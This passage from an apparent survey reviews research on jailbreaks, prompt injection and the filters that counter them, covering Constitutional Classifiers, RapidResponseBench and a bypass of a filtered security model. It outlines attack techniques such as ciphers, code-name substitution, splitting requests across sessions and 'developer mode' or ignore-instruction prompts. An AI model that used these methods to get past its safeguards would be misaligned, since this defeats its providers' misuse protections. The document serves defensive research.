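*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the variety of mechanisms directly. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but researchers train automated attackers for both in much the same way. The team had a language model explain how each successful attack worked, leaving out the details of the task. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far could explain attacks from a separate collection.

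Two existing training methods already encouraged variety in the text. With one, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on one target model and 0.35 on another. With the other, it stopped rising after the early stages. When He and colleagues rewarded the attacker for strategies that earlier successes did not explain, the scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This supports the view that attackers can achieve real variety, although the comparison was with only one family of attacks and a language model did the grading. It also suggests that training has to aim for variety of mechanism, because attackers do not reach it by varying their words.

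Other measures of variety can miss the repetition too. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts with distant embeddings may still use the same style of attack. Tava also compared the three-word sequences in prompts for the same question. The prompts shared very few of these sequences at both the start and end of training, so this measure showed no drop in variety, even though most of the prompts had come to share an opening.

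Sorting attacks into categories avoids some of these problems. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, uses the chance that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories. If pₖ is the share of successes in category k, this chance is

1 − Σ pₖ².

In Tava's first study, the figure for attack families falls from about 66% in the first three rounds to 56% in the last three. But broad categories can hide repetition. In one run, the successes became more evenly spread across families while the prompts within each family became more similar.

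### Variety is not naturalness

Naturalness is how closely an attack's prompts resemble those of ordinary users. An attack can have plenty of naturalness and very little variety, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because PAIR's prompts have some of both.

Strings of computed nonsense are the clearest case of varied prompts that a filter can still catch, because they can differ completely from one another and still all have high perplexity. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), removing the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity left 213 prompts from a nonsense attack and more than 1,030 from each of three fluent attacks. The filter measured only perplexity, so the differences between the nonsense strings gave them little protection.

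A prompt can have low perplexity without being natural. In the *OpenRT* tests, an attack that wraps the request in program code had a perplexity of about 5, compared with about 24 for PAIR. Code and repetitive templates are easy for a model to predict, even when no ordinary user would send them. The code attack also had a variety score of only 0.11, so a filter that looked for its template could catch it, even though it would easily pass a perplexity filter.

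### Conspicuous and ordinary-looking jailbreaks

The best recent evidence on naturalness comes from Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*. They turned 11 language models into filters by telling each to score requests from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and blocked any request that scored below 2. The instructions included a warning that requests might seek harmful output, but no description of any jailbreak. Xu and colleagues then applied eight published attacks to 100 harmful requests. In each test, the target was a second copy of the filter model.

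Five of the eight attacks were easy to recognise, with signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request in code. The other three resembled ordinary questions. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Attack | Passed the filter | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conspicuous* | | | |
| Program code | 2% | 61% | 2% |
| Cipher | 16% | 49% | 10% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 3% | 52% | 2% |
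| "Developer mode" text | 0.2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reversed text | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| *Ordinary-looking* | | | |
| Question about the past | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| Safety-training scenario | 53% | 16% | 9% |
| Novel-writing scenario | 50% | 54% | 35% |

The code attack had the highest ASR without a filter and almost never worked with one. The model that answered these prompts as a target could recognise them when its only task was to judge them. Questions about the past kept about three quarters of their ASR with a filter. The filters passed 3% of the nested scenes and 50% of the novel-writing requests, although both attacks use fiction. The odd wording of the nested scenes probably triggered the filters more than the use of fiction did.

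The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o let through 99% of the safety-training requests and 82% of the novel-writing ones. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini let through at most 8% of either kind, but between 49% and 86% of the questions about the past. So whether a jailbreak looks ordinary depends on the filter. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may block more.

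Some features of the study make the contrast look clearer than it is. Xu and colleagues described the two groups after seeing the pass rates and the filters' explanations, so the groups would be expected to match the results. They also had the 11 models rate how much each attack resembled normal requests. The ratings mostly agreed with the pass rates, but nobody checked them against human judgement, and a model that rates a request as normal will tend to let it pass. The ASRs for the ordinary-looking attacks may also be too high, because the judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse. That could include a history-book answer to a question about how people committed some crime in the past.

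The study also tested natural-sounding prompts with very little variety, since each attack used a single framing for all 100 requests. The questions about the past still got through three times in four, against filters that had not been designed to detect that framing. A provider that noticed the framing could look for it specifically.

Xu and colleagues tried this with their own attack, in which a language model writes new supporting details for every request. They had GPT-4o describe what a sample of the prompts had in common, then added a description of the pattern to the filter's instructions. On the original 100 requests, the share of prompts that passed changed as follows.

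| Version of the attack | Filter | General instructions | Told the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 65% | 15% |
| First | Qwen3 | 99% | 25% |
| Second | o4-mini | 53% | 8% |
| Second | Qwen3 | 100% | 23% |

The prompts differed in their details but shared a structure, and a filter given a written description of that structure blocked most of them. Xu and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to this informed filter, or measure how many legitimate requests it would block. It could block many, because the attack was designed to resemble people asking for help with a detailed problem.

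### Variety and the features a filter uses

A filter classifies each prompt by certain features, such as its opening words, its perplexity, its position in an embedding space or a model's judgement of its purpose. It treats two prompts with the same features alike, however different they look to a reader. Varying an attack therefore helps it get past a filter only if the variation changes the features that the filter uses.

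This weakens the argument that an attacker needs only one gap. An attacker who wants lasting access has to vary every feature the provider might use while keeping the prompts effective. The provider needs only one feature that most of the attack's prompts share and few legitimate prompts have. Such a feature is harder to find when the attack's prompts read naturally, because whatever they share is likely to be common in ordinary prompts too. An attack that is both varied and natural is therefore the hardest to filter by its form.

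Some features are also much easier to vary than others. A language model can change the wording of a prompt very easily, and the results of He and colleagues suggest that it can vary the mechanism too if it is rewarded for this in training. The harmful help that the attacker wants is much harder to vary, because a prompt that no longer leads to that help is useless to the attacker.

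## The view that filters should look for the harm, whatever the wording

On this view, providers should check a model's answers for harmful content, however the prompts are worded. Attackers can vary their prompts almost without limit, but many prompts lead to the same dangerous answer, so a filter that checks answers has fewer variations to cover. For example, a customer who wants the recipe for a restaurant's house sauce can ask for it in a play, a letter or a trial transcript, but the request succeeds only if the answer contains the recipe. A filter with a copy of the recipe could ignore the story and search the answer for the ingredients.

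*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a nearly ideal case for this approach. The model had to keep a few known secrets, and a simple program searched every answer for them before the user saw it. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The program did not need to recognise attacks because the list of secrets was short and fixed.

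Such a list cannot cover dangerous knowledge, because a model can explain a step in making a chemical weapon in thousands of ways, and much of the chemistry is also in textbooks. The provider therefore needs a classifier that can recognise harmful content in new forms. A classifier that checks the model's output still has an advantage over a safety reminder added to the prompt, which works only if the model keeps following it. However, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a model that checks its own output can catch only what it recognises as harmful.

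### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of such a filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they built classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic began with a constitution, a set of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allow high-school chemistry and information on the properties of household products. The company's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

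A language model without safety training then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in several ways at once. A question about purifying a restricted chemical is still labelled "harmful" when it appears in French, in code or in a play, which pushes the classifier to rely on what the versions have in common. Adding more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection. Another model generated new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, including long attacks and attacks spread over several turns. The training data also included harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

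The researchers trained two classifiers on this material. The first checks the prompt and also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, because the second checks only the answer and might not detect harm in a coded one. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer there.

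Since the service cannot undo a decision to stop, the highest score so far is the one that matters. If z_τ is the classifier's raw output after token τ, and σ converts it to a probability, the estimate after T tokens is

max σ(z_τ), over τ = 1, …, T.

Training on this maximum alone can be unstable because each example corrects the classifier at only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by correcting the score at every token and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

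### What the first tests showed

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests in a domain. It chose this target because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting one at all N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so this is only an illustration.

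Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Over two months, participants used a description of the system to try to get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from an unguarded model. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

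The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points by covering related topics. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. This supports the view that filters should look for the harm, because it suggests that participants who got past the filters often lost much of the harmful content in doing so.

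A comparison on a sample of the participants' prompts supports the same conclusion. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

The version that participants attacked, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude, which probably accounts for some of its resistance.

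The better-known figures come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including styles absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without, though these attacks were static. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and required 23.7% more computation.

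Anthropic let people adapt their attacks in a week-long public challenge in February 2025. The 339 participants spent a combined 3,700 hours or so and sent more than 300,000 messages to a model guarded by classifiers, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got all eight answers, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Successful methods included using ciphers and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

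### Answers in disguise

Those methods weaken the argument that the answer is the narrower place to check. If a customer and the cooking assistant agree to call each ingredient by the name of a city, the recipe will look like a travel plan to a filter that reads only the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the earlier classifiers in this way, and also by scattering pieces of a question through a longer harmless text. Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two attacks that combined both methods. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between those two scores as a sign that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

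Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It can recognise the travel plan as a recipe because it also reads the earlier agreement about city names. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so the team put a cheaper one in front of it to screen everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal.

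In the final version, the first stage is a probe that estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of many internal numbers the protected model computes as it generates text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

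Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious jailbreak if it got the version to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
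| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are small. At the earlier pair's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in the exchange classifier, so finding two could easily be luck. They found eight across all three newer versions, where the earlier rate would have given about 19, and that gap is harder to put down to chance. But the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments also changed.

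Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation required and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the first system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the earlier pair of classifiers. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

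### Looking for signs of concealment

Anthropic's classifiers learn to recognise disguised harmful requests by training on many examples of them. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do without that training. Their system has a language model sort the contents of a prompt into labelled parts, reconstruct the prompt from those parts alone, and compare the two versions. If an attacker has hidden a harmful request in the structure of some code, the sorting step will probably miss part of it, and the reconstruction will be vaguer than the original. The system treats this loss of detail as a sign of concealment. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt, and either check can block the prompt.

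Yin and colleagues measured what each check contributes by switching off the other. These are the ASRs on Qwen2.5-72B for three kinds of attack.

| Attack | No defence | Reconstruction only | Intent check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in code or cipher | 15% | 0.4% | 9% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45% | 34% | 5% | 5% |
| DAN-style texts | 43% | 42% | 33% | 25% |

Reconstruction worked very well on code and hardly at all on DAN. It detects complicated packaging rather than harm, so a fluent prompt can pass through it with the harmful request intact. Most of the protection against PAIR came from the intent check. The weak result on DAN is odd, because a simple list of known templates would stop many copies of that prompt. Filters for known texts are therefore still useful to a provider that looks for harm.

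The full system wrongly refused about 2% of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues also tested it against three automated attacks that adapted to it, which succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. The system added only 5% to the waiting time, because the checks run while the model is writing its answer. However, it makes several calls to a large model for every prompt, which would be expensive on a public service.

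### When it matters who is asking

Even a filter that interpreted every request correctly would sometimes wrongly block or allow one, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and harmful from another. Such requests are common in computer security. Anthropic divides security requests into four categories for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
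|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow |

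The second category is the hard one, because a tester hired by a company to break into its network needs the same help as a criminal would. Anthropic says context separates the two cases, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A prompt's wording cannot settle this, since anyone can claim to have permission. In the third category, Anthropic blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that it misses fewer harmful ones (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

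The categories also depend on what other tools can do. Searching for a software flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find it, and low-risk if other widely available models could. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk as those models improve, even if its wording and purpose stay the same.

Biology raises the same problem. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company wrote more detailed rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model, because the company cannot use better rules to tell who is asking.

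The main reply to this objection is to check the person separately. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some Claude models with looser biology filters. The provider then no longer has to infer from the prompt who is asking, but it does have to verify people reliably and notice if someone else gains access to an approved account.

### Requests split into innocent parts

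An attacker may also avoid asking for anything harmful. One customer could ask the cooking assistant which vinegar the kitchen buys, another how long the sauce simmers and a third what goes in last, and no single answer would contain the recipe. An attacker who splits up a task in this way needs no jailbreak, because each question is harmless by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures how much attackers can gain from doing this.

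The obvious reply is to review the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* formally defines the goal as stepping in as soon as any set of the messages so far adds up to something harmful. The messages in a set need not be consecutive, since an attacker can put unrelated questions between them. A conversation of 20 messages has more than a million possible sets, so a monitor cannot check them one by one and has to judge where the conversation is heading. The provider also cannot list every harmful goal in advance.

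Reviewing one conversation does not help if the attacker spreads the attack over several. *Magnet* (2026) studies this case with two goals, phishing and making a petrol bomb. An expert split each goal into parts, and a new assistant handled each part with no record of the others, so no single conversation contained the whole attack. *Magnet* aims to detect such misuse by tracking the capabilities a user gathers across sessions. That requires the provider to link the sessions, which is harder if the attacker opens several accounts.

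Splitting a task well also requires knowing which parts to ask for and how to put them together, and someone who knows this already has some of the expertise the task needs. The method is therefore less useful to the novices that Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop, although a language model can do some of the planning for them.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Every check misses something, so providers combine several. Besides filters and training the model to refuse, Luo and Han list defences that change the prompt, steer the model as it generates the answer, or revise the answer afterwards.

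If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time. Filters that tend to miss the same attacks do worse. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss the same 5.5% of prompts. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, and the second filter adds nothing.

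A provider should look for filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether a larger set of defences has this kind of diversity. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, the weak open model from 2023, and let an automated attacker adapt to each safeguard separately and then to the whole stack. A guard model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content stopped nearly everything, so they also tested the other six safeguards without it. The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguards, 65% with the best of the six and 57% with all six. They had predicted a 47% success rate against all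 six, based on the separate tests.

The safeguards clearly tended to fail on the same requests, but this may be because some requests are easier to get answered whatever is guarding the model, rather than because the filters share blind spots. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack twice on the unprotected model, the two runs also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Either way, a provider that multiplies the safeguards' miss rates together will overestimate its protection.

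The safeguards interacted on harmless prompts too. The unprotected model refused 8% of a set of 100. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, but all seven together refused 83%.

Of the safeguards, the guard model came closest to looking for harm whatever the wording, but its success depended on the attack. The first attack added sentences around the harmful request and left the request itself unchanged. It succeeded on 74% of requests without the guard and 3% with it. In the second attack, a language model rewrote the request after reading each reply. This attack tried far fewer prompts, about 24 per request compared with 720. It succeeded on 22% of requests without the guard and 19% with it, so the guard stopped few, if any, of its successes.

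Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the second attacker rewrote requests so that the guard classified them as harmless, although the automatic grader still rated the resulting answers harmful. A filter built to judge content can therefore still depend heavily on how the attacker phrases the request. The guard was a ready-made model, not retrained on these rewrites, whereas Anthropic trains its classifiers on many paraphrases of each harmful request. The result is therefore more a warning about guard models in general than a measurement of how Anthropic's would perform.

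## Does blocking a few examples stop their variants?

A provider that noticed the reworded requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test could retrain the guard model on some of them. Whether that would end the attack depends on how closely the attacker's next prompts resembled those examples, and this is where the two views first lead to different predictions. A few examples should be enough to stop the rest if recognisable attacks are soon blocked, but if variety protects an attack, the retrained guard will mostly stop prompts that the attacker would not have reused.

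A variant uses the same mechanism as the original prompt but different wording. If the restaurant's provider blocks the play about the old chef and the apprentice, a play about a retired baker and her niece is a variant. Asking for the ingredients one at a time is a new mechanism. A block on every play about cooks would stop the baker play but not the requests for single ingredients.

### One example and a thousand imitations

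The main test of this question is in *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues. People had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release, so the paper suggested that providers put less effort into building a filter that resists everything and more into responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The researchers built RapidResponseBench to test how well this could work.

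The test gives a defence a few successful examples of six published black-box attacks. It then measures the ASR of more attacks of the same kind, and of variants the researchers held back.

| Attack | Version in the examples | Variant held back |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewrites the prompt until it works | Same, with altered words and spellings |
| ReNeLLM | Request inside a table or program | Request inside a paragraph |
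| Skeleton Key | Instruction to answer with a warning | Same, with an added instruction |
| Many-shot | Many sample harmful answers | More samples |
| Crescendo | Conversation that turns harmful by degrees | Same, with the user's messages encoded |
| Cipher | Request in one code | Request in another code |

The examples, the same-kind attacks and the variants each drew on a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the requests. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider can recognise a harmful answer only after sending it, so all the defences worked on the prompt.

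One example is very little training data, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate more. The model summarised the strategy behind the example, then wrote 1,000 prompts per attack in the same style for other harmful requests. This method deliberately produces more attacks of the same kind, unlike automated red teaming, which uses similar tools to look for new kinds.

Five defences used the imitations. One retrained Llama Guard 2 on them, and another trained a simple classifier on their embeddings. A third had a language model write text patterns that matched them. A fourth gave the guard the five known attacks most similar to each incoming prompt. The fifth added a reminder to the prompt, after a model had adjusted the reminder until it neutralised known attacks.

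Retraining the guard worked best. Training it on one example of each attack cut the average ASR more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for the variants. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold so that refusals on the training data stayed at their earlier level, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly in the test.

When the researchers retrained the guard on copies of the single examples, the average ASR over both kinds of test was 12%. When they used 1,000 imitations of each attack instead, it was about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations had a smaller effect. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the remaining ASR by about 40%, but the ASR did not fall steadily across the models in between.

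Some of the imitations were poor. One was meant to be a jailbreak for bomb-making instructions but was instead a request for help building a device that warns the neighbours of an emergency. The guard evidently improved despite such mistakes, but training on many harmless prompts labelled as attacks could teach a filter to block harmless requests.

These results support the view that one example can be enough to stop most variants, including variants of PAIR, whose prompts differ a lot in wording. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody changed them in response to the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider retrains its filters may be able to design attacks with that method in mind.

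A persistent attacker could also still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. A variant that used to succeed 60% of the time would now succeed 4% of the time, and an attacker with 17 independent tries would have an even chance of at least one success. The provider would need to notice the failed tries, or retrain again on the one that worked.

### Why text patterns missed more variants

The text patterns were regular expressions, which describe sequences of characters that a program can search for. One pattern might match any prompt in which "chef" comes within ten words of "recipe". For each example and imitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts to write a pattern that matched the attack but none of a set of harmless prompts. The filter blocked a prompt if any pattern matched.

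With one example of each attack, the patterns cut the ASR of same-kind attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the retrained guard did. Peng and colleagues did not test why. It may be because a regular expression can match only the characters in a prompt, and several variants changed most of those characters by misspelling or encoding the text. For example, a pattern written for the chef and the apprentice will miss the baker and her niece, and it will also miss the chef if the customer misspells the word.

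The check against harmless prompts probably made the patterns even narrower. A broad pattern is more likely to match a harmless prompt and fail the check, so the patterns that pass tend to stay close to the attack they came from.

Adding text patterns covers more wordings, but retraining a guard on more examples can also teach it what the wordings share. The guard is a language model that already represents a good deal about meaning, and the imitations give it hundreds of prompts with the same strategy and different goals. As with the rewritten questions that Anthropic used for its classifiers, this training favours what the examples have in common. The results fit this explanation, since adding imitations cut the guard's ASR to about a ninth but only roughly halved the ASR for the text patterns.

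Working with meaning was not enough by itself, however. The classifier trained on embeddings also lost much of its effect on variants, and imitations only halved its ASR too. It draws a single boundary through embeddings that another model computed. If those embeddings don't reflect what makes a prompt a jailbreak, more examples can't change them, whereas retraining a guard changes how it represents the prompt.

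Text patterns are still useful as a first response to people who copy a prompt unchanged, because a provider can add one while it retrains a classifier.

### How much time a broad repair saves

In October 2026 Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how much it matters whether a repair covers one prompt or a whole family. Suppose N prompts get past a filter. In each round, testers pick one of the N at random, and the provider blocks it if it still works. When k prompts still work, the chance of picking one of them is k/N, so the next repair takes N/k rounds on average. The average time to repair all of them is

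N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/1 = N × H_N,

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For 1,000 prompts, H_N is about 7.485, so repairing them all takes about 7,485 rounds. Most of those rounds are spent on the last few prompts. The provider repairs the first 500 in about 693 rounds, but the last one takes 1,000 rounds on average because testers keep picking prompts that no longer work.

Now suppose the 1,000 prompts belong to ten equal families, and that blocking any member blocks its whole family. The same argument applies to families instead of prompts, so the average is 10 × H₁₀, or about 29 rounds. Ten families of a million prompts each would also take about 29 rounds, so an attacker gains nothing by writing more prompts of a kind that the provider can block as a group.

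That conclusion assumes, among other things, that testers are equally likely to find each family. A family that turns up in one round in a thousand takes an average of 1,000 rounds to find, however easy it is to block afterwards.

Another assumption is that each repair works completely. Majumdar and Chavan show that a provider can tolerate repairs that sometimes fail, as long as it gets more chances. If each attempt has a 50% chance of blocking the family, the number of rounds needed rises from 29 to about 59. Repairs that always miss a few prompts are a bigger problem. Suppose every repair blocks all but one of a family's 100 prompts. Across the ten families, ten prompts then remain, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up in a given round, and finding all ten at random takes nearly 3,000 rounds. The retrained guard in RapidResponseBench made incomplete repairs like these. An attacker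 who picks prompts at random would rarely hit one of the ten, but an attacker who searches for gaps might find them before the testers do.

The model also assumes that later updates never undo earlier repairs. But retraining can weaken protection that used to work, so Majumdar and Chavan suggest that providers keep a growing list of known attacks that every new version of a filter must block, and a list of harmless prompts that it must allow. A filter that passes this test still blocks the listed attacks, but it may no longer block other prompts in the same families.

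The most important assumption is that no new families appear. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a growing set of attacks. They give longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as one source of growth, because attacks that need many examples did not fit in shorter ones. If the set keeps growing, the provider can eventually repair every attack that exists today and still never reach a day when no attack works. In a small extension of their model, a new family appears every 50 rounds, and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each open family. A family then stays open for 100 rounds on average, so about two are open at any time, however long the provider keeps going.

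### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic had to make such a repair in public in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few security partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its filters were supposed to block. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to White House officials on 12 June. The same day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

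Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and described its method in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several steps. In one case, Anthropic says, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

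People disagreed about how serious this was. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Moussouris told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed out of line with the report.

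Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The episode shows that a provider with a full description of a jailbreak can build a targeted block in less than three weeks. It is weak evidence of how long the jailbreak would have lasted on a live service, because customers could not use the model during most of that time. The provider was also under unusually strong pressure to fix the model, since few jailbreaks lead a government to restrict the product.

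The 99% figure also doesn't show how well the new classifier blocks variants. Anthropic does not say how many prompts it tested, how much their wording differed, or whether anyone tried to get round the classifier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed with Anthropic that they were very strong, but Anthropic gives no figures for variants from those tests either. In RapidResponseBench, the closest equivalent to the 99% figure is the result for attacks of the same kind. The share of attacks that survived retraining was about 16 times as high for variants as for attacks of the same kind.

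Generalising may be especially hard here, because the Amazon researchers asked for the same thing that programmers ask for every day. Before the repair, Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic blocked the technique but acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* presents this as the outcome Moussouris had predicted. A broader classifier would stop more variants but also block more harmless requests, and the published figure does not show how broad this one is.

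A variant that gets past the block may not be very dangerous, though. Anthropic says the technique reached only requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless. It expects many such minor jailbreaks, and by 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Blocking a minor technique is weak evidence of how well a repair would hold against people who had found a universal jailbreak and a strong reason to keep it working.

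### Guards that learn while attackers adapt

The variants in RapidResponseBench did not change in response to the filter. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (September 2026) reported tests in which both attackers and guards could change. They first tested fixed guards against changing attackers, using harmful requests from a public collection and an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the target.

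Llama Guard 3 cut the ASR from 26% to 8% on jailbreaks that researchers had prepared in advance. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that revises its prompts based on the target's replies, succeeded on about 98% of requests with or without the guard. Against X-Teaming, another automated attacker, the guard lowered the ASR from 50% to 40%. With SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored collection, the ASR was 93% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 35% for X-Teaming.

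Le and colleagues then tested a defence that adds to its rules after each failure, without retraining the model. After the model finishes a task, the system calls the same model again to judge whether the result was harmful. If it was, the system stores a record of the attack and writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond. It groups similar rules under a more general one, which may also cover versions of the attack that have not yet occurred. For each new request, it adds up to three relevant rules, along with the general rules above them, to the model's instructions.

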